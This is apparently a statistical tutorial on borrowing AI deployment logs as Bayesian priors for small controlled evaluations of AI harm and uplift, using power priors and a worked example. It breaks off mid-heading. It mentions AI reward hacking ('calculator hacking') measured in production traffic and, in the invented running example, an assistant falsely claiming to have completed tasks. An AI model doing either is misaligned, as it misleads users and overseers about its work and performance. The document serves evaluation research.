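# Using deployment logs as prior information for AI harm and capability estimates

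## Deployment logs, controlled comparisons and prior information

A deployment log is a record of real use of an AI system, made without randomly assigning users or tasks to systems. A controlled comparison is a study that randomly assigns systems, or access to a system, or that runs several systems on the same fixed tasks. Evaluators use both to estimate how often a system causes harm and how much it helps its users. The logs of a popular product contain millions of conversations, while controlled comparisons usually have hundreds or thousands of observations. That is often too few to tell whether a new system causes a rare harm more often than the old one, or whether it gives its users a modest advantage.

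In Bayesian statistics, the standard way to bring outside information into a small study is to express what was known beforehand as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the study's data. Statisticians call it borrowing when data from outside a controlled comparison influence its estimate. Most borrowing methods come from clinical statistics, where a trial may have few patients but archived records of earlier patients are available. An evaluator with a small trial of a chatbot and a large log of its use is in a similar position, except that the people in the log chose what to ask and which product to use.

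### What a deployment log holds

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record that comes from running an AI system. A log can include the model's inputs (user messages, instructions) and outputs (responses, reasoning, tool calls). Tool calls are requests to run an outside function, such as a web search or a piece of code. A log can also include what the tools returned, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The definition covers both test runs and real use, and deployment logs are the logs that come from real use.

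Nothing on that list is a count of failures, so a grader, which can be a model or a person, has to read each conversation and label whether it contains the outcome. Graders differ a good deal in what they catch. Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals in their own test logs by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but a manual check found many refusals that used other words. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that grading is itself a source of variance, and they want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision next to the answer it judged. This is close to a requirement for using a log as prior information, because without the rubric nobody can check that a "failure" in the log is the same event as a "failure" in the trial.

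Logs also contain user feedback, though rarely as an explicit rating. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. It instructed its model grader to treat "looks good", or a move to a new topic without complaint, as success, and "try again" as failure. Users often give no reaction at all, and the grader tended to mark the work as successful when a user simply left.

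Logs also have gaps, some of them deliberate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and it excludes temporary chats, employees' chats, enterprise customers, API users, Codex and every conversation with a file attached. Graders labelled only the final response in each conversation, so the rates describe single responses, not whole conversations. Williams and colleagues say their estimates best represent this filtered sample, which is still very large compared with any trial.

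Sample size matters because many harms are rare. For example, a misbehaviour called calculator hacking, which is a form of reward hacking (scoring well by a route the designers did not intend), appeared in GPT-5.4's production traffic at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. At that rate, studies of 1,000 conversations would contain about 0.35 cases on average, and about 70% of them would contain none.

### Why controlled comparisons stay small

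The cheapest way to make a controlled comparison is to run systems on the same fixed tasks. Dubois and colleagues describe a run of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string, with ten attempts at each. If a second system attempts the same 40 challenges, any difference in scores cannot come from a difference in tasks. But no human users take part, so this kind of test cannot measure how much people gain from a system. To measure that, evaluators have to randomly assign people to work with or without the system.

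The most ambitious public attempt is the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous materials. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience to two groups, or arms. The 76 people in the Internet arm could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the study's network blocked language models. The 77 in the LLM arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

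The primary outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. In the LLM arm, 4 of 77 people completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the Internet arm. The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with model access cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

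Hong and colleagues had expected more completions. They had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per arm would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the rates they observed, they put the chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 at about 36%. An odds ratio of 2 would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%, an increase that would matter to biosecurity officials.

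The obvious remedy is a bigger trial, but trials are expensive. In a post of lessons for METR (2026), one of the investigators put the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and the labour at four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The investigator considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes trials about every six months as a check on the quicker tests that companies run before each release. Even at that pace, most models would never have a trial of their own.

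Software engineering has a related problem. Working without AI has become burdensome for developers, and METR (2026), in an update on its productivity experiments, describes selection problems that better compliance would ease. METR plans to run shorter and better-paid experiments and to make more use of observational data. Its study of Claude Code transcripts was a trial run of the observational approach. The estimated time savings ranged from roughly 1.5 to 13 times across seven members of staff. METR treats those figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people use the agent when they expect it to help. Epoch AI, a research institute, says its own estimate from coding output falls short of causal evidence because it lacks a comparison with engineers working without AI. Logs are plentiful and inexpensive, but the researchers who use them do not trust them on their own, so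 using them as a prior for a trial looks like a sensible compromise.

### Bayes' rule and the beta prior

Write θ for the probability that a system fails in one conversation. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of θ after the data, the posterior, as

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the prior, p(data | θ) is the likelihood (the probability of the data for a given θ), and ∝ means "proportional to". If a study finds y failures in n conversations, and the conversations are independent with the same θ, the likelihood is proportional to θ^y (1 − θ)^(n − y).

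The convenient prior for a rate is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) and a mean of a/(a + b). Multiplying it by the likelihood adds the exponents, and the posterior is another beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) and y failures in n conversations → Beta(a + y, b + n − y)

The parameter a therefore acts like the number of failures the analyst has already seen, and b like the number of conversations without one, so the prior counts as much as a + b observations. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate y/n, with a weight of (a + b)/(a + b + n) on the prior mean.

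Beta(1, 1) makes every value of θ equally likely before any data are seen. *LLM-Prior* (2025), which uses a language model to turn verbal beliefs into priors, treats it as the standard choice when no prior information is available. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is similar. Williams and colleagues use it without calling it a prior when they smooth the rate of K cases in N conversations to (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is the posterior mean under Beta(½, ½). This keeps a category with no cases from getting a rate of zero, which would make comparisons by ratio unusable. Neither prior has much effect on a study of 1,000 conversations.

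An informative prior does affect the estimate, and the biology trial shows how it can make the estimate worse. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record at forecasting) predicted that 27.0% of the LLM arm would complete the core sequence. Suppose an analyst had entered that forecast as a prior worth 100 participants, Beta(27, 73). After four of the 77 participants completed the sequence, the posterior would have been Beta(31, 146), with a mean of 17.5%, more than three times the rate observed in the laboratory. A Beta(1, 1) prior gives a posterior mean of 6.3%. The forecasters were well informed and the arithmetic is correct, but the estimate would have been far too high because the prior described easier tasks than the participants faced.

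### Borrowing inside a trial

In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues also borrowed information across the trial's five tasks. The core sequence had produced only nine completions, but there were many more successes on the easier tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the LLM arm succeeded, against 55.3% of the Internet arm. The researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that the LLM's effects on the different tasks come from a common distribution, so that results on one task inform the estimates for the others. The model also allowed for differences in skill between participants. Its priors were weakly informative, meaning that they ruled out little beyond absurd values.

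For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that the success rate was 1.42 times as high with LLM access as without it. The 95% credible interval, which is the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, was 0.74 to 2.62. The posterior probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

For the core sequence itself, the raw risk ratio was 0.79, which leans towards harm, but the model's estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which leans towards benefit. The change came from the model's structure and the results on the other tasks, not from new participants. A reader who doubts that success at keeping cells alive has much bearing on success at cloning has reason to doubt the 1.32 as well.

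Still, the conditions for this borrowing were favourable. Every observation came from the same 153 people, whom the investigators had randomised, in the same laboratory and with the same blind assessment. A deployment log has none of these protections. Even with them, Hong and colleagues warn against reading too much into the single tasks, since participants could choose what to attempt and had to pass some tasks before starting others.

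### A running example

In this example with invented numbers, a company runs an assistant that carries out tasks such as editing files and filling in forms. The company wants to measure how often the assistant falsely claims to have completed a task. System A is the current model and system B is the candidate to replace it. The company randomly assigns 1,000 conversations to each system, and graders find 12 false claims from A and 18 from B. The company also has a deployment log of A, with 400 flagged failures in 50,000 conversations.

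The company wants to estimate the difference between B's failure rate and A's for the users and tasks in the randomised comparison. Statisticians call a precisely defined quantity like this the estimand. With a Beta(1, 1) prior for each rate, the posteriors are Beta(13, 989) for A and Beta(19, 983) for B. The table gives their means and standard deviations in percentage points ("points"), and also shows what the log alone would imply about A.

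| Data (invented) | Failures | Conversations | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, randomised comparison | 12 | 1,000 | 1.30% | 0.36 points |
| B, randomised comparison | 18 | 1,000 | 1.90% | 0.43 points |
| A, deployment log alone | 400 | 50,000 | 0.80% | 0.04 points |

Without borrowing, the estimated difference is 1.90 − 1.30, or about 0.6 points. The two arms are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.36² + 0.43²) = 0.56 points. A normal approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1.7 points and a probability of about 86% that B fails more often than A. Most release committees would struggle to act on this result, because B's failure rate may well be about 50% higher than A's but may also be slightly lower. A conventional trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true failure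 rates of 1.2% and 1.8% would need about 6,400 conversations in each arm, more than six times what the company has.

Then there is the log. Its standard deviation for A's failure rate is about nine times smaller than the trial's, and the conversations are already on the company's servers. In the algebra of the beta prior, 400 failures and 49,600 other conversations are just two numbers to add to a and b, with the same standing as conversations from the trial. (The true precision is probably lower than 0.04 points. Heavy users contribute many conversations each, and METR warns against treating transcripts from the same person as independent.)

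The log in this example contains no conversations with B, so it can improve only the estimate of A's rate. Even if the company knew A's rate perfectly, the standard deviation of the difference would still be 0.43 points, all of it from B's arm.

A's failure rate also differs between the log (0.8%) and the trial (1.2%), and using the lower rate makes B look worse by comparison. Chance could explain the gap. If A's true rate in the trial were 0.8%, a sample of 1,000 would still contain 12 or more failures about 11% of the time. The users in the trial could also have brought harder tasks, or the graders could have applied a stricter rule. The right amount of borrowing from the log depends on which explanation is true, and the counts alone are not enough to determine that.

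### Whether anyone has done this

The clinical literature has two main methods for borrowing information cautiously from another source. A power prior discounts the log, so each logged conversation counts for less than one from the trial. A commensurate prior centres the trial's rate on the log's rate, with a spread that reflects how far apart the two may be. The review *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) draws a similar contrast between applying a discount and directly modelling the similarity of the two sources.

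Searches of arXiv and the web in late 2026 found no published AI evaluation that used deployment logs in either kind of prior. The searches did not cover AI in medical devices or driverless cars. Regulation and record-keeping are long established in both fields, so an example may exist there.

Bayesian methods are fairly common in AI evaluation. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, apply them to yes-or-no behaviours such as refusals, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a framework for hierarchical models of test results. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) comes closest to borrowing from outside data. It lets an evaluator use earlier evidence as a prior, for example an older model's benchmark results when scoring a newer one. Such test results raise few of the concerns that come with data from real users. The practical setting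 is closer in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, where Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) choose a replacement model for a question-answering service with 5.3 million interactions a month, but the Bayesian part of their method calibrates automated scores against a small number of human judgments.

Williams and colleagues have the data needed to use logs as prior information, but their main method instead replays logged conversations through a model before its release. As a baseline, they also forecast that each misbehaviour would be as common under the new model as under the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay method's average score across 20 categories was no better than the baseline's. This supports treating logs as prior information, since it means that an old rate can be quite informative about a new one. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models,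 so an old rate can also be a poor estimate of the new one.

The R package *hdbayes* fits power priors, commensurate priors and several related priors, so a lack of software is not what is limiting the practice. Access to data may be part of the reason. An evaluator needs both logs and trial results to combine them, but the large logs belong to the companies that run the products, while outside groups carried out the biology trial.

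## When a log and a controlled comparison measure the same thing

### One failure rate or the whole difference

The company in the running example could use the log of system A to sharpen its estimate of A's failure rate, and rely on the trial alone for B. If it also had a log of B, it could instead use the difference between the two logged rates as prior information about the difference in the trial. *A review of dynamic borrowing methods with applications in pharmaceutical research* (Lesaffre, Qi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between borrowing "control data" and borrowing "contrast data", meaning data on the effect of one arm against the other.

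Let θ_A and θ_B be the failure rates of systems A and B in the trial, and φ_A and φ_B their failure rates in the logs. Borrowing only system A's rate from the logs requires φ_A to be close to θ_A. Borrowing the difference between the systems requires φ_B − φ_A to be close to θ_B − θ_A, which can hold even when both logged rates are wrong. If a stricter grader adds 0.3 percentage points to each logged rate, the difference is still correct. But if the log's grader misses a third of each system's failures, the logged difference is a third too small, and only the ratio of the two rates is still correct.

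Borrowing a difference from the log requires a fair comparison inside the log. People who chose B may have brought harder tasks than people who stayed with A, which would confound the comparison. The difference must also carry over to the trial's users. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* gives three assumptions for carrying an effect across: consistency (roughly, that the system is the same well-defined thing in both places), exchangeability, and positivity (that the two populations overlap enough in the characteristics that matter).

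Clinical statisticians who borrow data from earlier studies mostly borrow control-group data. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* that earlier studies rarely tested exactly the same new treatment, while the control treatment tends to stay the same. An unreleased model is like the new treatment because it has no users and therefore no log. A company that compares released model A with unreleased model B can usually borrow only A's rate.

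In studies of how much AI helps people, by contrast, the product's log covers people who have the AI, and nobody keeps a matching log of people who work without it. For the biology trial, a chatbot provider's records could at best have described the LLM arm, and would rarely have shown whether a cell culture survived.

Any error in the borrowed arm's estimated rate produces an equal error in the estimated difference. If the company simply pooled the log with the trial's A arm, A's observed failure rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.81%, and the difference from B's 1.8% would rise from 0.6 to about 1.0 points. The new estimate is an improvement if the log and the trial measure the same rate, but otherwise most of the increase is bias. *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026) explains that random assignment protects the comparison between people in the trial, but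 the result depends on exchangeability once historical controls are added.

### Exchangeability

Let S = 1 for a conversation in the controlled comparison and S = 0 for one in the log. Let Y(A) be 1 if the conversation would contain a false claim of completion with system A, and 0 if it would not. The log and the comparison are marginally exchangeable for A if

E[Y(A) | S = 1] = E[Y(A) | S = 0]

which means that A's average failure rate is the same in both. Now let X stand for what both sources record about the user and the task, such as the language or the type of file. These recorded characteristics are called covariates. The log and the comparison are exchangeable given X if

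E[Y(A) | S = 1, X = x] = E[Y(A) | S = 0, X = x] for every x

*Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "conditional mean exchangeability" for the case where the recorded covariates fully explain any difference between the log and the controlled comparison.

Suppose that A fails on 0.4% of short tasks and 2.0% of long ones in both the log and the trial. If three quarters of the tasks in the log are short, A's overall failure rate there is 0.8%. If half of the tasks in the trial are short, A's overall failure rate there is 1.2%. Marginal exchangeability fails, but exchangeability given task length holds, so an analyst who reweights the log to half short and half long tasks gets the trial's rate of 1.2%. Zhu and colleagues use "covariate shift" for differences in recorded characteristics such as task length, and "outcome drift" for any difference in outcomes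 that remains after accounting for them.

X should describe the conversation before the system influenced it. The length of the task as the user first posed it is acceptable, but the number of turns isn't, because a failing assistant often makes the conversation longer. The analyst should also drop any kind of conversation that the trial could not have included.

Even a careful adjustment can leave outcome drift. *NP-LEAP* (2026) matched 104 of 343 historical patients to the 104 patients in a current study. Matching greatly reduced the differences in age, sex and height, but the survival curves of the two control groups still seemed to differ during the first year. A factor left out of the matching probably affected survival, and a log with few fields about its users can have the same problem.

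Statisticians also use "exchangeable" in a looser sense. Hatswell and colleagues call studies exchangeable if they are a random sample from a population of studies. The log's rate and the trial's rate may then differ, as long as both come from the same distribution. This is enough for a method that models how much the rate varies between sources, but pooling the data requires the two rates to be equal.

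### Pocock's criteria, applied to logs

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions that a historical control group should meet before researchers add it to the controls of a new trial. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) applies these conditions to electronic health records. Like deployment logs, these records are a by-product of a service and were not designed for research. Each condition has an equivalent for logs.

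1. The historical controls received the same, precisely defined treatment. For a log, the treatment is the model version together with everything the company has put around it: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), the tools, the safety filters and the sampling settings. Harton and colleagues can select patients who took the right drug, but the rest of their care may still differ from care in the trial. A log that records only the model's name leaves a similar doubt.

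2. They came from a recent study with the same eligibility rules. Neither health records nor logs are studies, so the analyst has to apply the trial's rules afterwards, as far as the recorded fields allow. The log's own exclusions matter too. A filter on attached files, like the one in Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT sample, would remove many of the file-editing tasks in the running example.

3. The method of evaluation was the same. Even for an outcome as clear as death, health records can miss between 10% and 70% of cases, according to Harton and colleagues. For logs, the condition requires the same grader, the same rubric and the same unit, whether that is a response or a whole conversation. Logs have an advantage here, because a company that has kept the text can run the trial's grader over it. This does not help when the evidence lies outside the text, for example in a file that the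 assistant did or did not change.

4. Important patient characteristics had a similar distribution. The equivalent is a similar mix of users and tasks. Harton and colleagues consider an exact match highly unlikely for health records. Analysts can adjust for the differences that they have on record.

5. The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators. Health records fail this by definition. A company that runs a trial inside its own product comes fairly close, but an outside group with paid participants doesn't. For a log, the point of the condition is the setting, which includes the interface, the usage limits, and whether people know that someone will check their work.

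6. Nothing else suggests that the results should differ. Harton and colleagues take some reassurance from records that cover the same period as the trial. The same period matters at least as much for logs, since companies change their products often and a new group of users can arrive within days.

Lesaffre and colleagues consider the six criteria too strict for practice. The criteria would rule out using adult data in a trial for children, for instance, which is one of the main reasons to borrow. Hatswell and colleagues replace them with questions about how far the sources differ and whether an adjustment could deal with the differences. The answers can still lead to discarding the historical data. They consider simple pooling acceptable only if the two sets of controls come from essentially the same study. Some researchers are less careful. Lesaffre and colleagues cite a review in which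 8 of 58 papers had pooled historical and current data completely.

Hatswell and colleagues apply their questions to a comparison in colorectal cancer. The trial tested the drug cetuximab, alone and in combination, in 329 patients at 11 centres, but it had no standard-care arm. Another team therefore searched patient notes at the three largest centres and found 66 people who had received standard care. These centres were a sensible source, but the team did not publish the patients' characteristics and had only survival data, whereas the trial's main outcome was the response rate. Nobody could use these controls for the main outcome without further assumptions, however similar the patients were.

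The conditions on treatment and evaluation should probably stay strict for deployment logs. If the log records a different system, or a different event under the same name, a larger log makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the mismatch. A different mix of tasks is less serious when both sources record the type of task. The condition on investigators matters least once the analyst has dealt with the others.

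### The gap as a sum of four parts

Kotecha, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging external data in the analysis of randomized controlled trials*, list the main reasons why outside data may not fit a trial. They include selection, unmeasured confounding, measurement error and subtle differences in how studies define the outcome. Without such problems, they write, one could simply pool the data. For a log of system A, the reasons fit into one equation:

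trial rate − log rate = population difference + confounding + outcome difference + chance

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Population difference | A's true rate in the trial's population, minus its rate if it handled every conversation in the product |
| Confounding | A's rate if it handled every conversation in the product, minus its rate in the conversations where users chose A |
| Outcome difference | A's rate in those chosen conversations by the trial's outcome measure, minus its rate by the log's measure |
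| Chance | The sampling error of the trial's rate, minus that of the log's rate |

The first two parts use the trial's outcome measure. Each part starts where the one before it ended, so the four add up exactly to the observed gap. The equation assumes that the log is of A, with the same version and system prompt.

If everyone who uses the product gets A, the confounding part is zero, because the conversations with A are all the conversations. Confounding becomes the central problem when the company borrows the whole difference between A and B from the log. B then has its own equation, which the company subtracts from A's. The subtraction cancels any population or outcome difference that is equal for A and B, but it generally doesn't cancel confounding, because the people who chose A are different from those who chose B.

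In the running example, the gap is 1.2% − 0.8% = 0.4 points. The standard error is 0.34 points for the trial's rate and 0.04 for the log's, so the gap's standard error is √(0.34² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.35 points. The observed gap is about 1.2 standard errors, and a 95% interval for its systematic part (everything except chance) runs from about −0.3 to 1.1 points. The company wants to measure a difference between A and B of about 0.6 points, and the interval includes biases larger than that difference.

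The gap is not significant by the usual standard, but this does not show that the log and the trial agree. Zhu and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not imply negligible bias, and critics of borrowing have long objected that small control arms cannot detect such bias. That objection applies here. If the log's rate is treated as known, an exact two-sided test at the 5% level would reject equality only if the trial found at least 15 failures from A, or at most 2. If the trial's true rate were 1.2%, the test would reject equality about 23% of the time.

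The company can estimate the total gap, though not well, but it cannot estimate the parts from the two failure counts. Harder tasks in the trial could account for the whole 0.4 points, and so could a stricter grader. Or harder tasks could add 0.6 points while a more lenient grader subtracts 0.2. All of these explanations predict the same counts, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish between them. Another million logged conversations would reduce only the log's 0.04 points of sampling error. To separate the parts, the company needs a sample of the log labelled by the trial's grader, records of the task type in both sources, or data from a period in which it assigned users to systems at random.

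When a company borrows only A's rate, only the sum of the gap's parts matters, but knowing the parts helps the company estimate that sum. The trial's own estimate of the gap is no use for correcting the log, because adding it to the log's rate gives 0.8% + 0.4 points = 1.2%, which is the trial's rate again, with all of the trial's uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, in which methods that model the bias flexibly can use up most of the information on learning the bias, so that the outside data add little. The log improves the estimate only if the company has some other reason to believe that the gap is small, and the best reasons concern the parts. A company that has regraded the log and matched the tasks can defend a much narrower range for the gap than −0.3 to 1.1 points.

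Knowing how much each factor contributes to the difference between the two rates also helps reveal accidental agreement. If harder tasks add 0.4 points and a lenient grader removes 0.4, the rates match and the log looks ideal, but they would diverge once someone improved the grader.

### Hard cases

Suppose the company releases B to a random 5% of its users and leaves the rest on A. The resulting log is also a controlled comparison, because users were assigned at random. The comparison is free of confounding as long as the analysis counts people in the group they were assigned to, even if some of them switch back to A.

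A's conversations from before the rollout are a weaker basis for comparison. The same problem arises in platform trials, which add new treatments during the trial and compare them with a shared control group. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, count patients as concurrent controls only if they could have been assigned to the new treatment. Patients who joined the control arm before the treatment was added are non-concurrent, and including them can bias the result if outcomes change over time. Of the 37 European and American regulatory guidelines they reviewed on non-concurrent and external controls, 30 raised non-comparability as a concern. By the same rule, a business customer whom the company left out of the rollout is not a concurrent control either, even for conversations in the same week.

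A rollout can also supply prior information for a trial with other users. It measures the difference between A and B without confounding, so the company only has to judge whether that difference holds for the trial's users, tasks and outcome measure. But B must already be in public use, so the rollout comes too late to inform the decision on whether to release it.

Next, suppose someone changed A's system prompt halfway through the log without telling the evaluation team. The first 25,000 conversations had 250 failures (1.0%) and the last 25,000 had 150 (0.6%). The overall rate is still 0.8%, but neither version of the assistant fails at that rate. The relevant gap is 0.6 points if the trial used the new prompt and 0.2 if it used the old one, rather than 0.4.

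The company should then keep only the half of the log that matches the trial. This loses little precision, as the standard error of a rate from 25,000 conversations is still only about 0.05 or 0.06 points. The log is also large enough to reveal the change, because the drop of 0.4 points is about five standard errors within the log, whereas a gap of the same size between the log and the trial is barely more than one. Plotting the failure rate by week is therefore an easy check to make before any borrowing. The plot can't prove that the prompt caused the drop, since a wave of new users could produce the same step, but it does show that the log should not go into the analysis as a single rate.

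Finally, the log may come from the previous version of A. This fails Pocock's condition on treatment, and matching users or regrading conversations won't fix it, because the log contains no conversations with the current version. The looser kind of exchangeability may still hold if the company is willing to assume that successive versions tend to have similar failure rates, but it would then have to decide how similar. Rates often changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between the GPT-5 models that Williams and colleagues compared. A factor of 1.5 would turn a logged rate of 0.8% into 0.5% or 1.2%, so an ordinary version change could produce the entire gap in the running example.

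## Power priors

A company that can't rule out a gap between its log and its trial can take a simple precaution, which is to count each logged conversation as a fraction of a conversation. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen turned this idea into a formal prior in 2000. Their power prior is

p(θ | log, a0) ∝ p(log | θ)^a0 × p0(θ)

where θ is system A's failure rate, p(log | θ) is the likelihood of the log, and a0 is a number between 0 and 1. The last factor, p0(θ), is the initial prior, meaning the prior that the analyst would have used without the log. If a0 = 0, the log has no influence. If a0 = 1, the power prior is the ordinary posterior from an analysis of the log, and a logged conversation counts as much as one from the trial. Statisticians call a0 the discounting parameter, which is a little confusing, since a higher a0 means a smaller discount.

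### The beta-binomial form

For counts of failures, the calculation is easy. Suppose the log has y0 failures in n0 conversations. Its likelihood is proportional to θ^y0 (1 − θ)^(n0 − y0), and raising this to the power a0 multiplies both exponents by a0. With an initial Beta(1, 1) prior, the power prior is therefore

Beta(1 + a0·y0, 1 + a0·(n0 − y0))

*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the same form for historical control groups with yes-or-no outcomes. The trial's y failures in n conversations then update the prior in the usual way:

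Beta(1 + a0·y0 + y, 1 + a0·(n0 − y0) + n − y)

The log adds the equivalent of a0·n0 conversations. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) calls this number the approximate effective sample size of the prior. It is usually easier to think about than a0.

The failure rate among the borrowed conversations is y0/n0 for any a0. The power prior assumes that the log and the trial share the same θ and has no term for a difference between them. If the log is biased, a small a0 gives the bias less weight but does not correct it.

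### The discount in the running example

The table combines A's 12 failures in 1,000 trial conversations with the log's 400 in 50,000, at four values of a0. B's posterior stays at Beta(19, 983).

| a0 | Conversations borrowed | Posterior for A | A's mean rate | B minus A | In posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(13, 989) | 1.30% | 0.60 points | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | Beta(21, 1981) | 1.05% | 0.85 points | 1.7 |
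| 0.1 | 5,000 | Beta(53, 5949) | 0.88% | 1.01 points | 2.3 |
| 1 | 50,000 | Beta(413, 50589) | 0.81% | 1.09 points | 2.5 |

The conclusion depends on a0. By a normal approximation, the probability that B fails more often than A is 86% without the log, 96% at a0 = 0.02 and more than 99% with the whole log. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once a0 reaches about 0.036, equivalent to borrowing 1,800 conversations from the log. Values of 0.02 and 0.05 would both sound cautious, but only 0.05 gives an interval that excludes zero, so people could choose between them according to whether they want to release B.

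Greater precision explains only a small part of the change. The standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.56 to 0.43 percentage points, the lowest it can go given the uncertainty in B's arm. If the log had made A's estimate more precise but left its mean at 1.30%, the difference would have risen from 1.1 to only 1.4 standard deviations. The rest of the rise, to 2.5, comes from the log's lower failure rate, and it is bias if the two sources measure different rates.

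### Fixing a0 in advance

The most transparent option is to fix a0 before anyone has seen the trial's results, then report how the conclusion changes at other values. Chen and Lu (2026) report in *On the Computation of Normalized Power Priors* that analysts frequently choose values such as 0.3 or 0.5. These may be sensible when the earlier study is about as large as the new one. But a0 = 0.3 would borrow 15,000 of the company log's 50,000 conversations, fifteen times as many as A has in the trial. It is safer to decide how many conversations the log should count for and divide that number by 50,000 to get a0.

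How many should it count for? Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives a formula that depends on how much the two sources differ. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. Here it is the average amount, per logged conversation, by which the log-likelihood favours the log's true rate over the trial's true rate. The best a0 is the one whose prior best predicts the trial's data, scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For a model with one unknown rate, it is

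a0 = 1 / (2·n0·D + 1)

The number of borrowed conversations, a0·n0, then never exceeds 1/(2D), however large the log is.

Suppose the log's true rate is 0.8%. If A's true rate in the trial is 0.9%, the formula gives about 7,300 borrowed conversations, or an a0 of 0.15. It gives about 2,200 if A's true rate is 1.0%, and 646 if it is 1.2%. A log of five million conversations would raise the 646 only to 654.

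Reznik also compares discounting the whole log with using a random subset of the same effective size at full weight. Discounting predicts better, because the prior is then based on a more precise estimate of the log's rate. This result doesn't apply to dropping conversations for a specific reason, such as an outdated system prompt.

The formula requires D, which depends on A's true rate in the trial, and the company does not yet know that rate. A rough guess is good enough, because using twice the best a0 worsens the total log score by only about 0.15. A company that has regraded part of its log and matched the tasks may be able to say that the rates probably differ by about 0.1 points, but would find it much harder to justify setting a0 to 0.15. The formula picks the a0 that best predicts A's outcomes, so a company that worries more about wrongly blocking B than about wrongly releasing it,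 or the reverse, may prefer another value.

### Estimating a0 from the trial

Another option is to choose the a0 under which the trial's results were most probable. This approach is an example of empirical Bayes, which means setting part of a prior from the data that the prior will be combined with. For failure counts, the probability of the trial's result at a given a0 is

m(a0) = (n choose y) × B(1 + a0·y0 + y, 1 + a0·(n0 − y0) + n − y) / B(1 + a0·y0, 1 + a0·(n0 − y0))

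where B(·, ·) is the beta function. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) uses a similar beta-binomial likelihood for several earlier studies at once, each with its own discount, and finds the maximum numerically.

In the running example, m is about 0.001 at a0 = 0, 0.060 at a0 = 0.02 and 0.049 at a0 = 1. The maximum is almost exactly at 0.02. At that value, the log's standard error grows from 0.04 to about 0.28 points, so a gap of 0.4 points is no longer very surprising. With a much smaller a0, the prior would spread its probability over many results far from the 12 failures that the graders found. (For normal data, widening the prior in this way is equivalent to allowing a certain variance between the sources, a link that Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024) work out in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical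 Models*.)

The trial is very weak evidence against pooling everything, because its result is only about 1.2 times as probable at a0 = 0.02 as at a0 = 1. The estimate of 0.02 looks cautious because it gives the log exactly as much weight as A's own arm, but it is unstable. If the graders had found 10 failures from A instead of 12, the estimate would have been 1, and the number of conversations borrowed would have risen from 1,000 to 50,000. The interval for θ doesn't reflect this instability, because the posterior treats a0 as known once the analyst has plugged in the estimate.

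*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) explains that when the sources conflict severely, the estimate can be exactly zero if the outcome is a count and the initial prior is proper, meaning its total probability is one. With normal data and a flat initial prior, the estimate always stays above zero, so some borrowing remains however badly the sources disagree.

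### Giving a0 its own prior

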